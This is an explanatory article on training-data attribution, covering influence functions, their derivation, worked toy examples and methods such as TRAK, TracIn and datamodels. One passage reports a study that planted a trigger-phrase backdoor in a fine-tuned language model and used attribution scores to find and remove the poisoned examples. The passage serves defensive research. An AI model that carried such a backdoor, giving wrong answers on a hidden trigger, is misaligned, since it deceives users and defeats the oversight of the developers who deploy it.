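# Training-data attribution: how reliable influence functions and similar methods are, and how to validate them

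## What attribution scores are and how influence functions compute them

Training-data attribution estimates how much each example in a machine-learning model's training data contributed to something the trained model does. The behaviour being studied is called the query. It may be a single output, such as the label an image classifier gives one photograph, or an average over a set of test items. An attribution method takes the model, its training data and the query, and returns a real number for each training example, called its attribution score. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines attribution methods in this way. Developers use the scores to look for mislabelled or deliberately poisoned examples, to work out why a model made an error, and to choose data for the next model.

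A list of $n$ scores is of little use until we define what the scores should predict. They are usually meant to predict a counterfactual, which is what the model would do if a given example had not been in its training data. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) posed this question for modern machine learning. The examples that most affect a prediction need not resemble the query. In one of the paper's tests, an image network correctly classified a photograph of a fish, and some of the training images that had helped it most were photographs of dogs, which a search for similar images would have missed.

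Leave-one-out retraining answers the counterfactual question directly. It deletes one example, retrains the model on the rest, and measures how much the model's output on the query changes. Doing this for $n$ examples requires $n$ training runs. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) used a small image classifier that took 17 seconds on one A100 graphics processor to train on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training photographs. Training on the full collection would take about twice as long, so leaving out each photograph once would take about 20 days on the same processor. If a single training run took a day, it would take 137 years, and the training sets of language models hold far more than 50,000 examples.

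Retraining also has to be repeated, because training is partly random. The programmer chooses a number, called the seed, that fixes the random parts, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Two models trained on identical data with different seeds can behave differently on the same input, so a single retraining run can't separate the effect of the missing example from chance. An exact shortcut is unlikely. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, point out that for multilayer networks, determining one example's exact effect can be NP-complete in the worst case, and nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for such problems. The alternative is to approximate the effect, and the influence function is the best-known way to do so.

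### The derivation

An influence function replaces the second training run with a derivative. Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss, the number that measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on example $z$, and let training minimise the average loss over the $n$ examples:

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)$$

Write $\hat\theta$ for the parameters at the minimum. Koh and Liang do not delete an example outright. They give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ and consider the parameters that would minimise the altered loss:

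$$\hat\theta_{\epsilon}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\{R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)\}$$

Setting $\epsilon=0$ gives the original model. Setting $\epsilon=1/n$ has the same effect as adding a second copy of $z$ to the training set, and setting $\epsilon=-1/n$ removes $z$, because the extra term cancels its share of the average.

At a minimum the gradient (the vector of slopes) is zero. This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so

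$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

Now differentiate with respect to $\epsilon$. The parameters depend on $\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ also stands in front of the second term, which gives

$$\left[\nabla^2 R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)\right]\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

Set $\epsilon$ to zero. The bracket reduces to $\nabla^2R(\hat\theta)$, the Hessian $H$, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss and describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. Solving for the derivative yields the influence of $z$ on the parameters:

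$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

A vector of parameter changes is hard to interpret, so one more step carries the result over to the query. If $f(\theta)$ is the measured quantity, for instance the loss on a test item, the chain rule multiplies by the gradient of $f$:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,f)=-\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

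Deleting $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$, so the predicted change in the query is $-\frac{1}{n}\mathcal{I}(z,f)$. The estimate is linear in $\epsilon$, so adding a second copy of $z$ has the same predicted effect with the opposite sign.

The example's gradient is large when the model fits the example badly, so examples with high loss tend to get large scores. The query's gradient shows which parameter changes affect the query. The inverse Hessian between them measures what Koh and Liang describe as the resistance of the other training points, so a push moves the model further in directions that the rest of the data hardly constrains. They left this factor out for a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. For a test image of a 7, every training 7 then appeared helpful and every training 1 harmful, because pixel values are never negative. With the inverse Hessian included, many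 training 7s turned out to be harmful.

Apart from the Hessian $H$, the formula requires little computation. For each query, we compute the product of $H^{-1}$ and the query's gradient once, and each training example then requires only its own gradient and a dot product. With $p$ parameters, $H$ has $p^2$ entries, and forming and inverting it takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations. A network with a million parameters, small by present standards, has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so most of the engineering in this field aims to avoid working with the full matrix.

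### Assumptions, damping and signs

The derivation requires three conditions. The loss must be twice differentiable, so that the Hessian exists. It must also be strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), because otherwise a unique optimum and the inverse Hessian may not exist. Finally, training must have reached that lowest point, because the second line of algebra assumes that the gradient is zero. Logistic regression with a little regularisation meets all three conditions. Using such a model, Koh and Liang took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on a misclassified handwritten digit, retrained without each in turn, and found that the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

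Deep networks do not meet these conditions, since their loss has many minima and developers usually stop training before reaching any. The Hessian may then have zero or negative curvature in some directions. The standard fix is damping, which adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to the diagonal and inverts $H+\lambda I$ instead. Without damping, a gradient is multiplied by 1,000 in a direction with curvature 0.001. With $\lambda=0.01$, the value Koh and Liang used for a small convolutional network, the factor drops to about 91. Where curvature is negative, $\lambda$ must be larger than its magnitude. Damping makes the calculation possible, but it also slightly changes what is being estimated, because it has the same effect as an extra penalty for moving away from the trained parameters. Whether the result still predicts anything has to be tested, and for language models *From Reweighting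 to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the data.

The sign of an influence score means different things in different papers. Koh and Liang's score measures the effect of giving a training example extra weight, so when $f$ is a loss, a positive score marks a harmful example. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) defines the influence function for dropping an example, which reverses the sign. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) starts from extra weight but adds a minus sign, so a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence. Park and colleagues describe their version as the effect of extra weight but print it without the minus sign, which strictly makes it the effect of removing weight.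 Hammoudeh and Lowd use positive for helpful throughout, and call helpful examples proponents and harmful ones opponents. Switching convention reverses the ranking, so anyone who deletes the "top" thousand examples under the wrong one removes the best data instead of the worst. Retraining a small model without one high-scoring example shows which convention is in use, by whether $f$ rises or falls on the query.

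### An example that can be checked by hand

A toy model has one parameter, $\theta$, and four training examples: 1, 2, 3 and 10. The loss on an example $x$ is half the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-x)^2$. The average loss is lowest when $\theta$ is the mean, 4. The gradient for an example there is $4-x$, and the Hessian is 1, because the second derivative of half a square is 1 everywhere.

For the example 10 the gradient is $-6$, so the influence on the parameter is $-1\times(-6)=6$: extra weight on 10 pulls the mean upward. Deletion means $\epsilon=-1/4$, and the estimated change is $-1.5$. The true change is $-2$, since the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The same arithmetic for every example gives this:

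| Example deleted | Gradient at $\theta=4$ | Estimated change in mean | Actual change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +0.75 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | +0.50 | +0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| 10 | −6 | −1.50 | −2.00 |

Every estimate is three quarters of the truth. So the sizes are wrong and the ranking is exact.

The estimate falls short because the influence function is a linear approximation. With extra weight $\epsilon$ on 10, the optimum is exactly $(4+10\epsilon)/(1+\epsilon)$, and the influence function follows the tangent to this curve at $\epsilon=0$. This approximation keeps the Hessian at 1, although deleting the example removes its contribution to the curvature and lowers the Hessian to 3/4. Dividing $-1.5$ by 3/4 gives the exact change, $-2$. With $n$ examples the factor is $(n-1)/n$, which makes little difference for a mean of 50,000 numbers.

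A query adds another approximation. Suppose the query is the loss on a test value of 6. Its gradient at $\theta=4$ is $-2$, and Koh and Liang's score for the example 10 is $-(-2)\times 1\times(-6)=-12$. The score is negative, so 10 is helpful. The predicted effect of deleting it is $-12\times(-1/4)=+3$, but the loss actually rises from 2 to 8, a change of $+6$. The extra error arises because the test loss is curved and the formula uses only its slope at 4. The estimates still rank the four examples correctly for this query, but not for a test value of 4.5. In that case they rank 1 as the best example to delete, yet deleting it leaves the loss unchanged because the mean moves from 4 to 5, and both are equally far from 4.5.

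Researchers usually measure agreement between two orderings by rank correlation. Spearman's version replaces each value with its rank and computes the ordinary correlation between the ranks, which runs from $-1$ for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Between the last two columns of the table it is 1. Rank correlation suits scores whose sizes are unreliable, and a widely used benchmark, the linear datamodeling score, applies it to models retrained on random subsets of the data. However, it can be high even when the top item is wrong. If two orderings of four items differ only by a swap of the first and second, their rank correlation is still 0.8.

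The ranking in the table is exact only because the model is a mean. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) restates a long-known formula for linear regression, in which the true effect of deleting example $i$ equals the influence estimate divided by $1-h_i$. The term $h_i$ is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that is high when its inputs are unusual among the training data. The mean example has no inputs to differ, so every leverage is $1/4$ and all the estimates are too small by the same factor. In an ordinary regression, leverages differ and the order can change. An example with an estimated effect of 1.2 and leverage 0.1 has a true effect of 1.33, while one with an estimate of 1.0 and leverage 0.5 has a true effect of 2.0. The paper proves that such reversals can displace even the most influential example from first place in a model that satisfies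 every assumption of the derivation. Outliers, which investigators are often looking for, are most at risk of being ranked too low.

Rubinstein and Hopkins found the same bias in practice. They fitted logistic regressions to five datasets of images, emails and sounds, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples at a time, and compared the predicted effects with those of refitting. Influence functions typically underestimated the effect. Dividing each example's estimate by one minus a generalised leverage brought the predictions close to the truth with almost no extra computation. The corrected and uncorrected estimates agreed when examples far outnumbered parameters or when regularisation was strong. They diverged as the number of parameters approached the number of examples, so uncorrected estimates may be less reliable for larger models.

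Influence estimates are also wrong for groups, because they sum the members' estimates and true effects are not additive. Deleting both 3 and 10 from the four numbers has an estimated effect of $0.25-1.5=-1.25$, but the mean actually falls by 2.5, from 4 to 1.5. Duplicates make the error larger. With the data 1, 2, 10 and 10, deleting one 10 lowers the mean by about 1.42, and deleting both lowers it by 4.25, three times as much. Adding the exact leave-one-out effects of the two 10s would still miss a third of that drop.

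### From regression diagnostics to neural networks

The influence function comes from robust statistics, the study of how badly a few wrong observations can distort an estimate. Frank Hampel introduced it in work that began with his 1968 doctoral thesis and appeared in its best-known form in 1974. His function is the derivative of an estimate as the population shifts slightly towards one chosen point. Louis Jaeckel developed a closely related method, the infinitesimal jackknife, in 1972. In 1977, Dennis Cook proposed diagnostics that measure how deleting an observation changes a linear regression, and in 1982 he and Sanford Weisberg published the result that later papers cite for the formula above. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) describes how these deletion diagnostics converge to Hampel's derivative in large samples.

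Early applications were small. Koh and Liang mention one from 1980 with 24 observations and 10 parameters. Their own paper brought the method into deep learning, mainly by showing how to compute the product of the inverse Hessian and a vector without writing down the matrix. In one demonstration, they trained a logistic regression to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing most of the children from the training data so that three of the four who remained were readmitted. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not explain why, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked children. The cause was clear from the influence scores for one misjudged child, where the four children in the training data each scored 30 to 40 times higher in magnitude than the next example. By 2023, Grosse, Bae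 and colleagues had computed influence estimates for language models with up to 52 billion parameters, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

### The families of methods

To reach that scale, Grosse and colleagues approximated the Hessian. They start from the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and add damping. Their method, EK-FAC, treats the network's layers as independent and represents each layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. It then refits the strength of the curvature in each direction. The inversion becomes feasible because it involves two small matrices per layer instead of one matrix for the whole network.

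TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, treats the trained network as linear in its parameters and compresses each example's gradient to a short vector by random projection. It then applies the leave-one-out approximation for logistic regression to these vectors and averages over several trained models. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found that, for models with fewer parameters than examples, the linear treatment and the projection can both introduce errors large enough to disrupt the exact ranking, though examples with much larger true influence still get much larger scores. Gradient similarity drops the Hessian altogether and scores an example by the dot product of its gradient with the query's, or by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine prevents examples from ranking highly for every query just because their gradients are large.

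Trajectory-based attribution follows an example's effect through the recorded steps of training. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which estimates how much the query's loss fell whenever training used the example. At each saved checkpoint, TracIn takes the dot product of the example's and the query's loss gradients and multiplies it by the learning rate, then adds up the results. More demanding variants differentiate through the training procedure to estimate how the final model would respond to a change in one example's weight, accounting for the learning-rate schedule and when the example appeared (*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, 2024).

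Datamodels use retraining instead of derivatives. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, recorded which images each one had seen, and fitted a linear regression that predicts a classifier's output on a given image from that record. The regression coefficients are the attribution scores. The same classifiers can be reused for every query, so the average compute per query falls as the number of queries grows, but the first query requires a great deal of compute.

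The attribution methods that need the least compute do not estimate how the model would differ without a given training example. Representation similarity ranks training examples by how close the model's internal activations on them are to its activations on the query. BM25, a standard text-search formula, does not use the model. It ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight and correcting for document length. Both are still worth running. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods for language models on selecting data, filtering toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. No method was best on every task, and simpler baselines were competitive enough that choosing an attribution method over them involved trade-offs.

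## Deciding what the score should predict

We have to decide what an attribution score should predict before we can judge its accuracy, because two methods can rank the same training examples differently without either being wrong. Gradient similarity estimates how one more training step on an example would change the finished model, while leave-one-out retraining measures how the model would have turned out without the example. If the model learned a lot from an example early in training and has nothing left to learn from it, gradient similarity will be near zero, but the leave-one-out effect may be large.

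Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, split this decision into three choices, which together form a specification. The behaviour $B$ is the number we measure on the query, such as its loss. The intervention is the change we make to a training example, such as deleting it or giving it extra weight. The training process turns that change into a new model, for instance by retraining from scratch or by taking one gradient step from the finished model. If $\hat\theta$ is the finished model and $\theta_k$ the model that results from intervening on example $k$, the influence of $k$ on the query $q$ is

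$$I(q,k)=\mathbb{E}\left[B(q;\theta_k)-B(q;\hat\theta)\right]$$

where the expectation averages over the random parts of training. If two methods share a specification and still disagree, at least one of them has an approximation error. If their specifications differ, both can be exact and still disagree.

### Where the common methods sit

The usual form of each method implies the following choices:

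| Method | Behaviour | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | A linear readout on the query | Add an auxiliary loss that ignores the label | One gradient step |
| Gradient similarity | Query loss | Give the example extra weight | One gradient step |
| Trajectory-based attribution | Query loss | Give the example extra weight | Combine effects over the recorded steps |
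| Influence functions | Query loss | Give the example infinitesimal extra weight | Re-optimise near the finished model |
| Leave-one-out retraining | Any | Delete the example | Retrain |

Li and colleagues construct a training step that reproduces feature similarity, even though feature similarity does not seem to involve training. They freeze the network's features $\phi(x)$ and put a linear readout $w^\top\phi(x)$ on top. One gradient step that raises the readout on training example $x_k$ adds $\eta\,\phi(x_k)$ to $w$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The readout on the query $q$ then rises by $\eta\,\phi(q)^\top\phi(x_k)$, which is the similarity score times a constant. The calculation does not use the label of $x_k$, so feature similarity gives a correctly labelled image and a mislabelled copy of it the same score.

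Gradient similarity and influence functions both compute a score of the form $-\nabla B^\top R\,\nabla L$. They differ only in $R$, which describes how the parameters respond to the training example. Gradient similarity uses $R=\eta I$, the response to a single gradient step, while influence functions use $R=H^{-1}$, the response to re-optimisation. To attribute a different behaviour with either method, we only need to replace the query loss in $\nabla B$ with a measure of that behaviour.

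### Changing one choice at a time

Li and colleagues tested how much each choice matters on a model simple enough for exact answers, a regularised logistic regression on 20,000 clothing images from FashionMNIST. They ranked 1,000 candidate training images for each of 1,000 queries and compared rankings by Kendall's $\tau$, the share of image pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order.

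They first varied the behaviour being predicted. A classifier produces a raw score, called a logit, for each label and then converts the logits to probabilities. Replacing the query's loss with the logit of its correct label gave a $\tau$ of only 0.408, so about 30% of pairs changed order. A logit can rise without making its label more probable if the other logits also rise. The hard margin, which subtracts the largest competing logit from the correct label's logit, agreed better with the loss, with a $\tau$ of 0.747. A soft margin gave exactly the same ranking as the loss because each is a monotonic function of the other.

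That equivalence holds for a single query but can fail for an average over several test items. The gradient of the loss weights each item by one minus the probability of its correct label, so an item whose correct label has a probability of 50% gets fifty times the weight of one at 99%. The gradient of the log-odds of the correct label weights both items equally, even though the log-odds is also a monotonic function of the loss.

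Changing the intervention had a smaller effect. Deleting an image produced almost the same ranking as giving it an extra weight of $10^{-5}$ ($\tau=0.980$), but agreement fell to $\tau=0.771$ when the extra weight was 0.1. Changing the training process had the largest effect. Rankings after one gradient step and after five were nearly identical ($\tau=0.957$), but the one-step ranking was almost unrelated to the one from the inverse Hessian ($\tau=0.043$). Comparing gradient similarity (the one-step ranking) with an influence function (the inverse-Hessian ranking) is therefore a poor check on either.

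In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, changing the behaviour or the training process had similar effects, but the ranking for deletion no longer correlated with the ranking for extra weight ($\tau$ of −0.052 and 0.060 at two weights). The network had probably not reached a minimum, so both calculations may partly reflect the effect of optimising it further.

### Choosing the behaviour

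Most studies use the query's loss as the behaviour to predict, and this choice can affect which method looks best. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with 20% label noise, then ranked those images by their estimated harm to predictions on 5,000 images with trusted labels. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for finding the mislabelled images. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.2.

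| Method | Loss | Correct label's logit | Hard margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| Influence function | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

The influence function easily beats TracIn when the behaviour is the loss, but TracIn is slightly ahead when each method uses the behaviour that works best for it. Deleting the top 10% of TracIn's ranking and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.20 percentage points when the behaviour was the logit, compared with 1.06 when it was the loss.

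These results depend on the attribution method as well as the choice of behaviour, because different behaviours suited different methods. Exact counterfactuals would have taken too much compute here, so the experiment cannot show whether a poor result comes from a badly chosen behaviour or a badly approximated one. To choose between behaviours in practice, a developer needs some training examples already known to be faulty.

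The choice of what to predict can matter even more for language models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions with explanations, after giving 500 of them a wrong final answer and another 500 an explanation taken from a different question. Scores for the answer's logit or margin found the wrong answers with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.64 to 0.94, depending on the method. Scores for the loss on the explanation did hardly better than chance, at 0.11 to 0.13. Averaging the loss over the whole response dilutes the effect of the few tokens that carry the answer. For the swapped explanations, the explanation loss worked better, with gradient similarity reaching 0.596 compared with 0.242 for the answer margin.

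In another test they planted a backdoor, so that a trigger phrase in certain contexts made the model give a wrong answer. TracIn found the 500 poisoned examples with an area of 0.872 using the answer's logit, 0.481 using the loss on the whole response and 0.104 using the loss on the explanation. Retraining without the top 10% of examples in the logit ranking cut the backdoor's success rate from 80.9% to 5.3%, close to the 5.0% from deleting the poisoned examples. The results also depended on the query, and no behaviour scored above 0.309 when the prompt or the target answer no longer matched the backdoor.

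Sometimes the score should predict a contrast between two sentences. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that show a given grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence scores found those sentences. For reflexive pronouns, they had to take the influence on a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", and subtract the influence on "The boy hurt herself", which cancels whatever the two sentences share. The same was true of words such as "anymore" that normally need a negative. For facts, and for sentences with "there are", the correct sentence alone gave a ranking similar to that from the contrast.

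### What influence functions estimate in a neural network

The training process is harder to specify for an influence function than for the other methods, because researchers apply the damped formula to networks that do not meet the conditions of its derivation. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argue in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the result approximates what they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Computing the PBRF for a deletion involves starting from the finished model and raising the loss on one training example, while penalising changes to the model's parameters and to its outputs on the training set.

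In symbols, let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped and $h_i(\theta)$ the network's output on training example $i$. The PBRF is

$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}}(\epsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\big(h_i(\theta),h_i(\theta^s)\big)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$$

As before, $\epsilon=-1/n$ corresponds to deleting $z$, and $\lambda$ is the damping. $D_i$ is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss $\ell_i$ at a new output $y$ lies above the tangent at the old output $y^s$:

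$$D_i(y,y^s)=\ell_i(y)-\ell_i(y^s)-\nabla\ell_i(y^s)^\top(y-y^s)$$

If the loss is half the squared error, $D_i$ is half the squared distance between the new and old outputs. The true label cancels, so the first term penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier predictions, whether or not they were correct.

This definition fixes the derivation because $\theta^s$ minimises the whole expression at $\epsilon=0$, even if training stopped early: $D_i$ is never negative for the usual losses, and it is zero when the output has not changed. Differentiating as in the original derivation then gives $-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s)$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix. The damped formula that researchers had used to approximate retraining is therefore the exact derivative of the PBRF. Grosse and colleagues adopted the PBRF as the target for their language-model estimates, and *Steering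 by Influence* (2026) still uses it to justify damped scores.

### The five parts of the gap

Bae and colleagues measured how far the PBRF is from leave-one-out retraining. For each network, they deleted 20 training examples, one at a time, and moved from retraining to the influence estimate in five stages. The table shows the average distance each stage moved the network's outputs on the training set. Output scales differ between models, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

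| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer diagnosis | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small fully connected network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| AlexNet, handwritten digits | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
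| Autoencoder, handwritten digits | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| Two-layer transformer, newspaper text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The warm-start gap arises because leave-one-out retraining starts from the initial weights, whereas an influence function estimates an optimum near the trained ones. The starting point makes no difference if there is only one optimum. But suppose only one training example contains a certain feature and there is no weight decay. Once we delete that example, the feature's weight receives no gradient. Retraining from the trained weights therefore leaves that weight unchanged, so the model keeps what it learned from the deleted example, which a model trained from scratch would never learn.

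Damping causes the proximity gap. More damping makes the later approximations easier but widens this gap.

The toy data 1, 2, 3 and 10 illustrate the problem of non-convergence. Suppose training stopped at $\theta=3$, before reaching the mean of 4. If it continues without the 10, it ends at 2, a change of −1. If it continues with all four numbers, it ends at 4, a change of +1. The effect of the deletion is the difference, −2, but comparing the retrained model with the unfinished one would show only −1. The PBRF avoids this problem by treating 3 as the optimum. Without damping, it gives a change of −2.33 for this deletion, and the influence function gives −1.75. Bae and colleagues also tried subtracting the effect of longer training directly. For a small network on handwritten digits, this raised the rank correlation between influence estimates and the results of continued training from −0.14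 to 0.53. The estimates' correlation with the PBRF was 0.81.

Linearisation error comes from following a tangent instead of the PBRF itself. In the toy example, it is the difference between −1.75 and −2.33. Solver error comes from stopping the iterative calculation of the inverse-Hessian product early. An influence estimate differs from the PBRF only because of these two errors, which add up to about 8 in the transformer, compared with 150 for the other three.

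The predicted changes in test loss follow the same pattern. Across five networks trained on handwritten digits, influence estimates had rank correlations of −0.08 to 0.12 with retraining from scratch and 0.52 to 0.99 with the PBRF. These figures are rough, because with 20 deletions a rank correlation must exceed about 0.45 to be distinguishable from chance, and noise in the individual retraining runs could hide a weak relationship.

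### Five assumptions and a time limit

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, examined five assumptions behind influence functions and the trajectory method TracIn:

1. The loss is convex, so that each weight $\epsilon$ leads to one set of final parameters. They prove that this is unnecessary if the Hessian is invertible. For each small $\epsilon$ there is then exactly one nearby point where the altered loss has the same gradient as before, and the influence formula gives the direction towards it.
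2. Inverting the Hessian is numerically stable. In their image network the most negative curvature was about −5, while regularisation was around 0.0001, far too small to compensate. Their remedy is to use only the directions with the largest curvature in absolute value.
3. The path of training does not matter. Even if a suitable optimum exists nearby, nothing guarantees that retraining would reach it. Following the effect of $\epsilon$ through every training step removes this assumption.
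4. The effects of separate training steps add up, as they do in TracIn. In fact, a change at one step alters the gradients at all later steps. The full derivative has an extra term for this, containing the Hessian at each step.
5. The final parameters change roughly in proportion to $\epsilon$. This fails as training continues. Their upper bound on the distance between the original and altered runs is proportional to $\epsilon S(1+e^{2AS})$, where $S$ is the sum of the learning rates so far and $A$ limits how sharply the loss and its gradient can change.

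They think the first four can be fixed but the fifth is a real limit. In experiments with BERT, a language model, and a ResNet image classifier, the distance between runs did grow exponentially, even with identical batch order and random settings. They then reduced the weight of 32 training examples, one at a time, and compared the predicted and actual changes in loss on 16 test examples as training went on. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps and then fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation for TracIn peaked at about 0.3 and then faded.

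Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence scores predict only what a limited amount of further fine-tuning would do, and that testing them against retraining from scratch is a mistake. There is good evidence for a limit on single runs, but it doesn't justify rejecting retraining as a test, because the average effect over many seeds can stay predictable even when two individual runs drift apart.

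They also propose a way to correct wrong predictions within this limit. They take the 50 training examples that most support the wrong prediction, change their labels to the right answer and fine-tune for at most 50 steps. This corrected far more of BERT's errors than the same procedure with random examples that shared the wrong label, but the ResNet's success rate was only 2% higher. Fine-tuning on the examples that most oppose the wrong prediction also worked for BERT but not for the ResNet, where only 54% of those examples had the right label.

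### What an accurate proximal response can tell us

Because the damped formula is by construction the derivative of the PBRF, close agreement with the PBRF shows only that the linear approximation and the solver work well. This is useful to anyone improving an estimator, but it doesn't establish that the PBRF predicts anything a developer cares about.

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) notes that the PBRF objective is tailored to influence functions and proposes a more ordinary test, which is to continue training the finished model with and without an example, average over 100 seeds and compare the outputs. This measures how sensitive the finished model is to the example, whereas retraining from scratch measures how much the example contributed to the model. On tabular data, influence functions agreed only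 moderately with the results of further training, and all methods did considerably worse on CIFAR-10 images and film-review sentences. Gradient similarity agreed more closely than influence functions at first, but its agreement declined as training continued, while theirs held up.

The PBRF helps find suspicious examples. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of a set of handwritten digits and ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. Checking the top 20% of the PBRF's ranking found over 80% of the mislabelled images, while checking a random 20% would find about 20% of them. This task only requires bad labels to rank high, so the sizes of the scores can be wrong. The PBRF also suits small repairs to an existing model, like the corrections by Schioppa and colleagues, because they start from the finished parameters and stay close to them.

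The PBRF does not measure what the model would have been like if it had been trained without a given example. Claims for credit or compensation depend on that, as do decisions about which data to use for the next model. The PBRF starts from a model that has already learned from the example and raises the loss on it, so the model may keep skills or facts that it learned partly from that example.

Deleting large groups is also a problem because Bae and colleagues saw linearisation error rise sharply as they removed more data. A developer who ranks groups correctly may still misjudge how much deleting them will change. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) cites earlier work in which predictions had high rank correlations with retraining results but large errors in size. Models trained in several stages are also difficult, because the optimum near the final parameters reflects only the last stage's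 loss. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* uses saved checkpoints to handle these models and models that have not converged.

### Writing down a specification

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model on 20,000 question-and-answer pairs, and the model then completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". A specification for this error takes four steps:

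1. Name the decision. The developer wants to know which pairs to delete before fine-tuning again, so the scores should predict the effect of repeating the fine-tuning without them.
2. Write the behaviour as a formula, including its sign. Here it is $\log p(\text{Sydney})-\log p(\text{Canberra})$, averaged over five phrasings of the question. The probability of "Sydney" alone would also pick out pairs that merely make city names more likely.
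3. State the intervention and its size. The developer will delete the 200 highest-scoring pairs together, because several pairs may teach the same mistake and deleting one would leave the others in place.
4. State the training process. Fine-tuning restarts from the same pretrained model, with the same learning-rate schedule and number of steps, and the developer averages the result over several seeds. With the number of steps fixed, each remaining pair appears about 1% more often.

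The developer can now compare this with what the chosen method estimates. A damped influence function can use the behaviour from step 2 exactly. However, it estimates the effect of an infinitesimal change to one pair at a time, followed by re-optimisation near the finished model, so it matches neither the intervention nor the training process. The 200 pairs it ranks highest are therefore a hypothesis about the cause of the error. To test it, the developer can repeat the fine-tuning without those pairs and check whether the log-probability difference falls further than it does without 200 comparable pairs chosen at random.

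## Estimating influence from the finished model

An influence function needs only the final parameters, the training data and the loss, so it can be computed even when nobody saved checkpoints during training. The obstacle is the inverse Hessian in the formula. For a ResNet-9, a small image network with about 2 million parameters, storing the Hessian as 32-bit numbers would take about 16 terabytes.

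Inverting the matrix would be unreliable even if it fitted in memory. A deep network's parameters can move in many directions with almost no change in the loss. The curvature in those directions is close to zero, and the inverse divides by it, so small estimation errors have large effects. If the true curvature in one direction is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.002, the factor applied to the gradient in that direction falls from 1,000 to 500. If the estimate is −0.001, the factor becomes −1,000, which reverses that direction's contribution to the score. In a direction with curvature 1, an error of 0.001 would change the factor by only about 0.1%.

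Practical methods therefore avoid computing the inverse itself. Most replace the Hessian with a better-behaved matrix and compute only the product of its inverse with the query's gradient.

### The Gauss-Newton matrix

The usual replacement is the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$. For one training example, the Hessian of the loss splits into two terms:

$$\nabla^2_\theta L = J^\top H_y J+\sum_j\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_j}\nabla^2_\theta\, y_j$$

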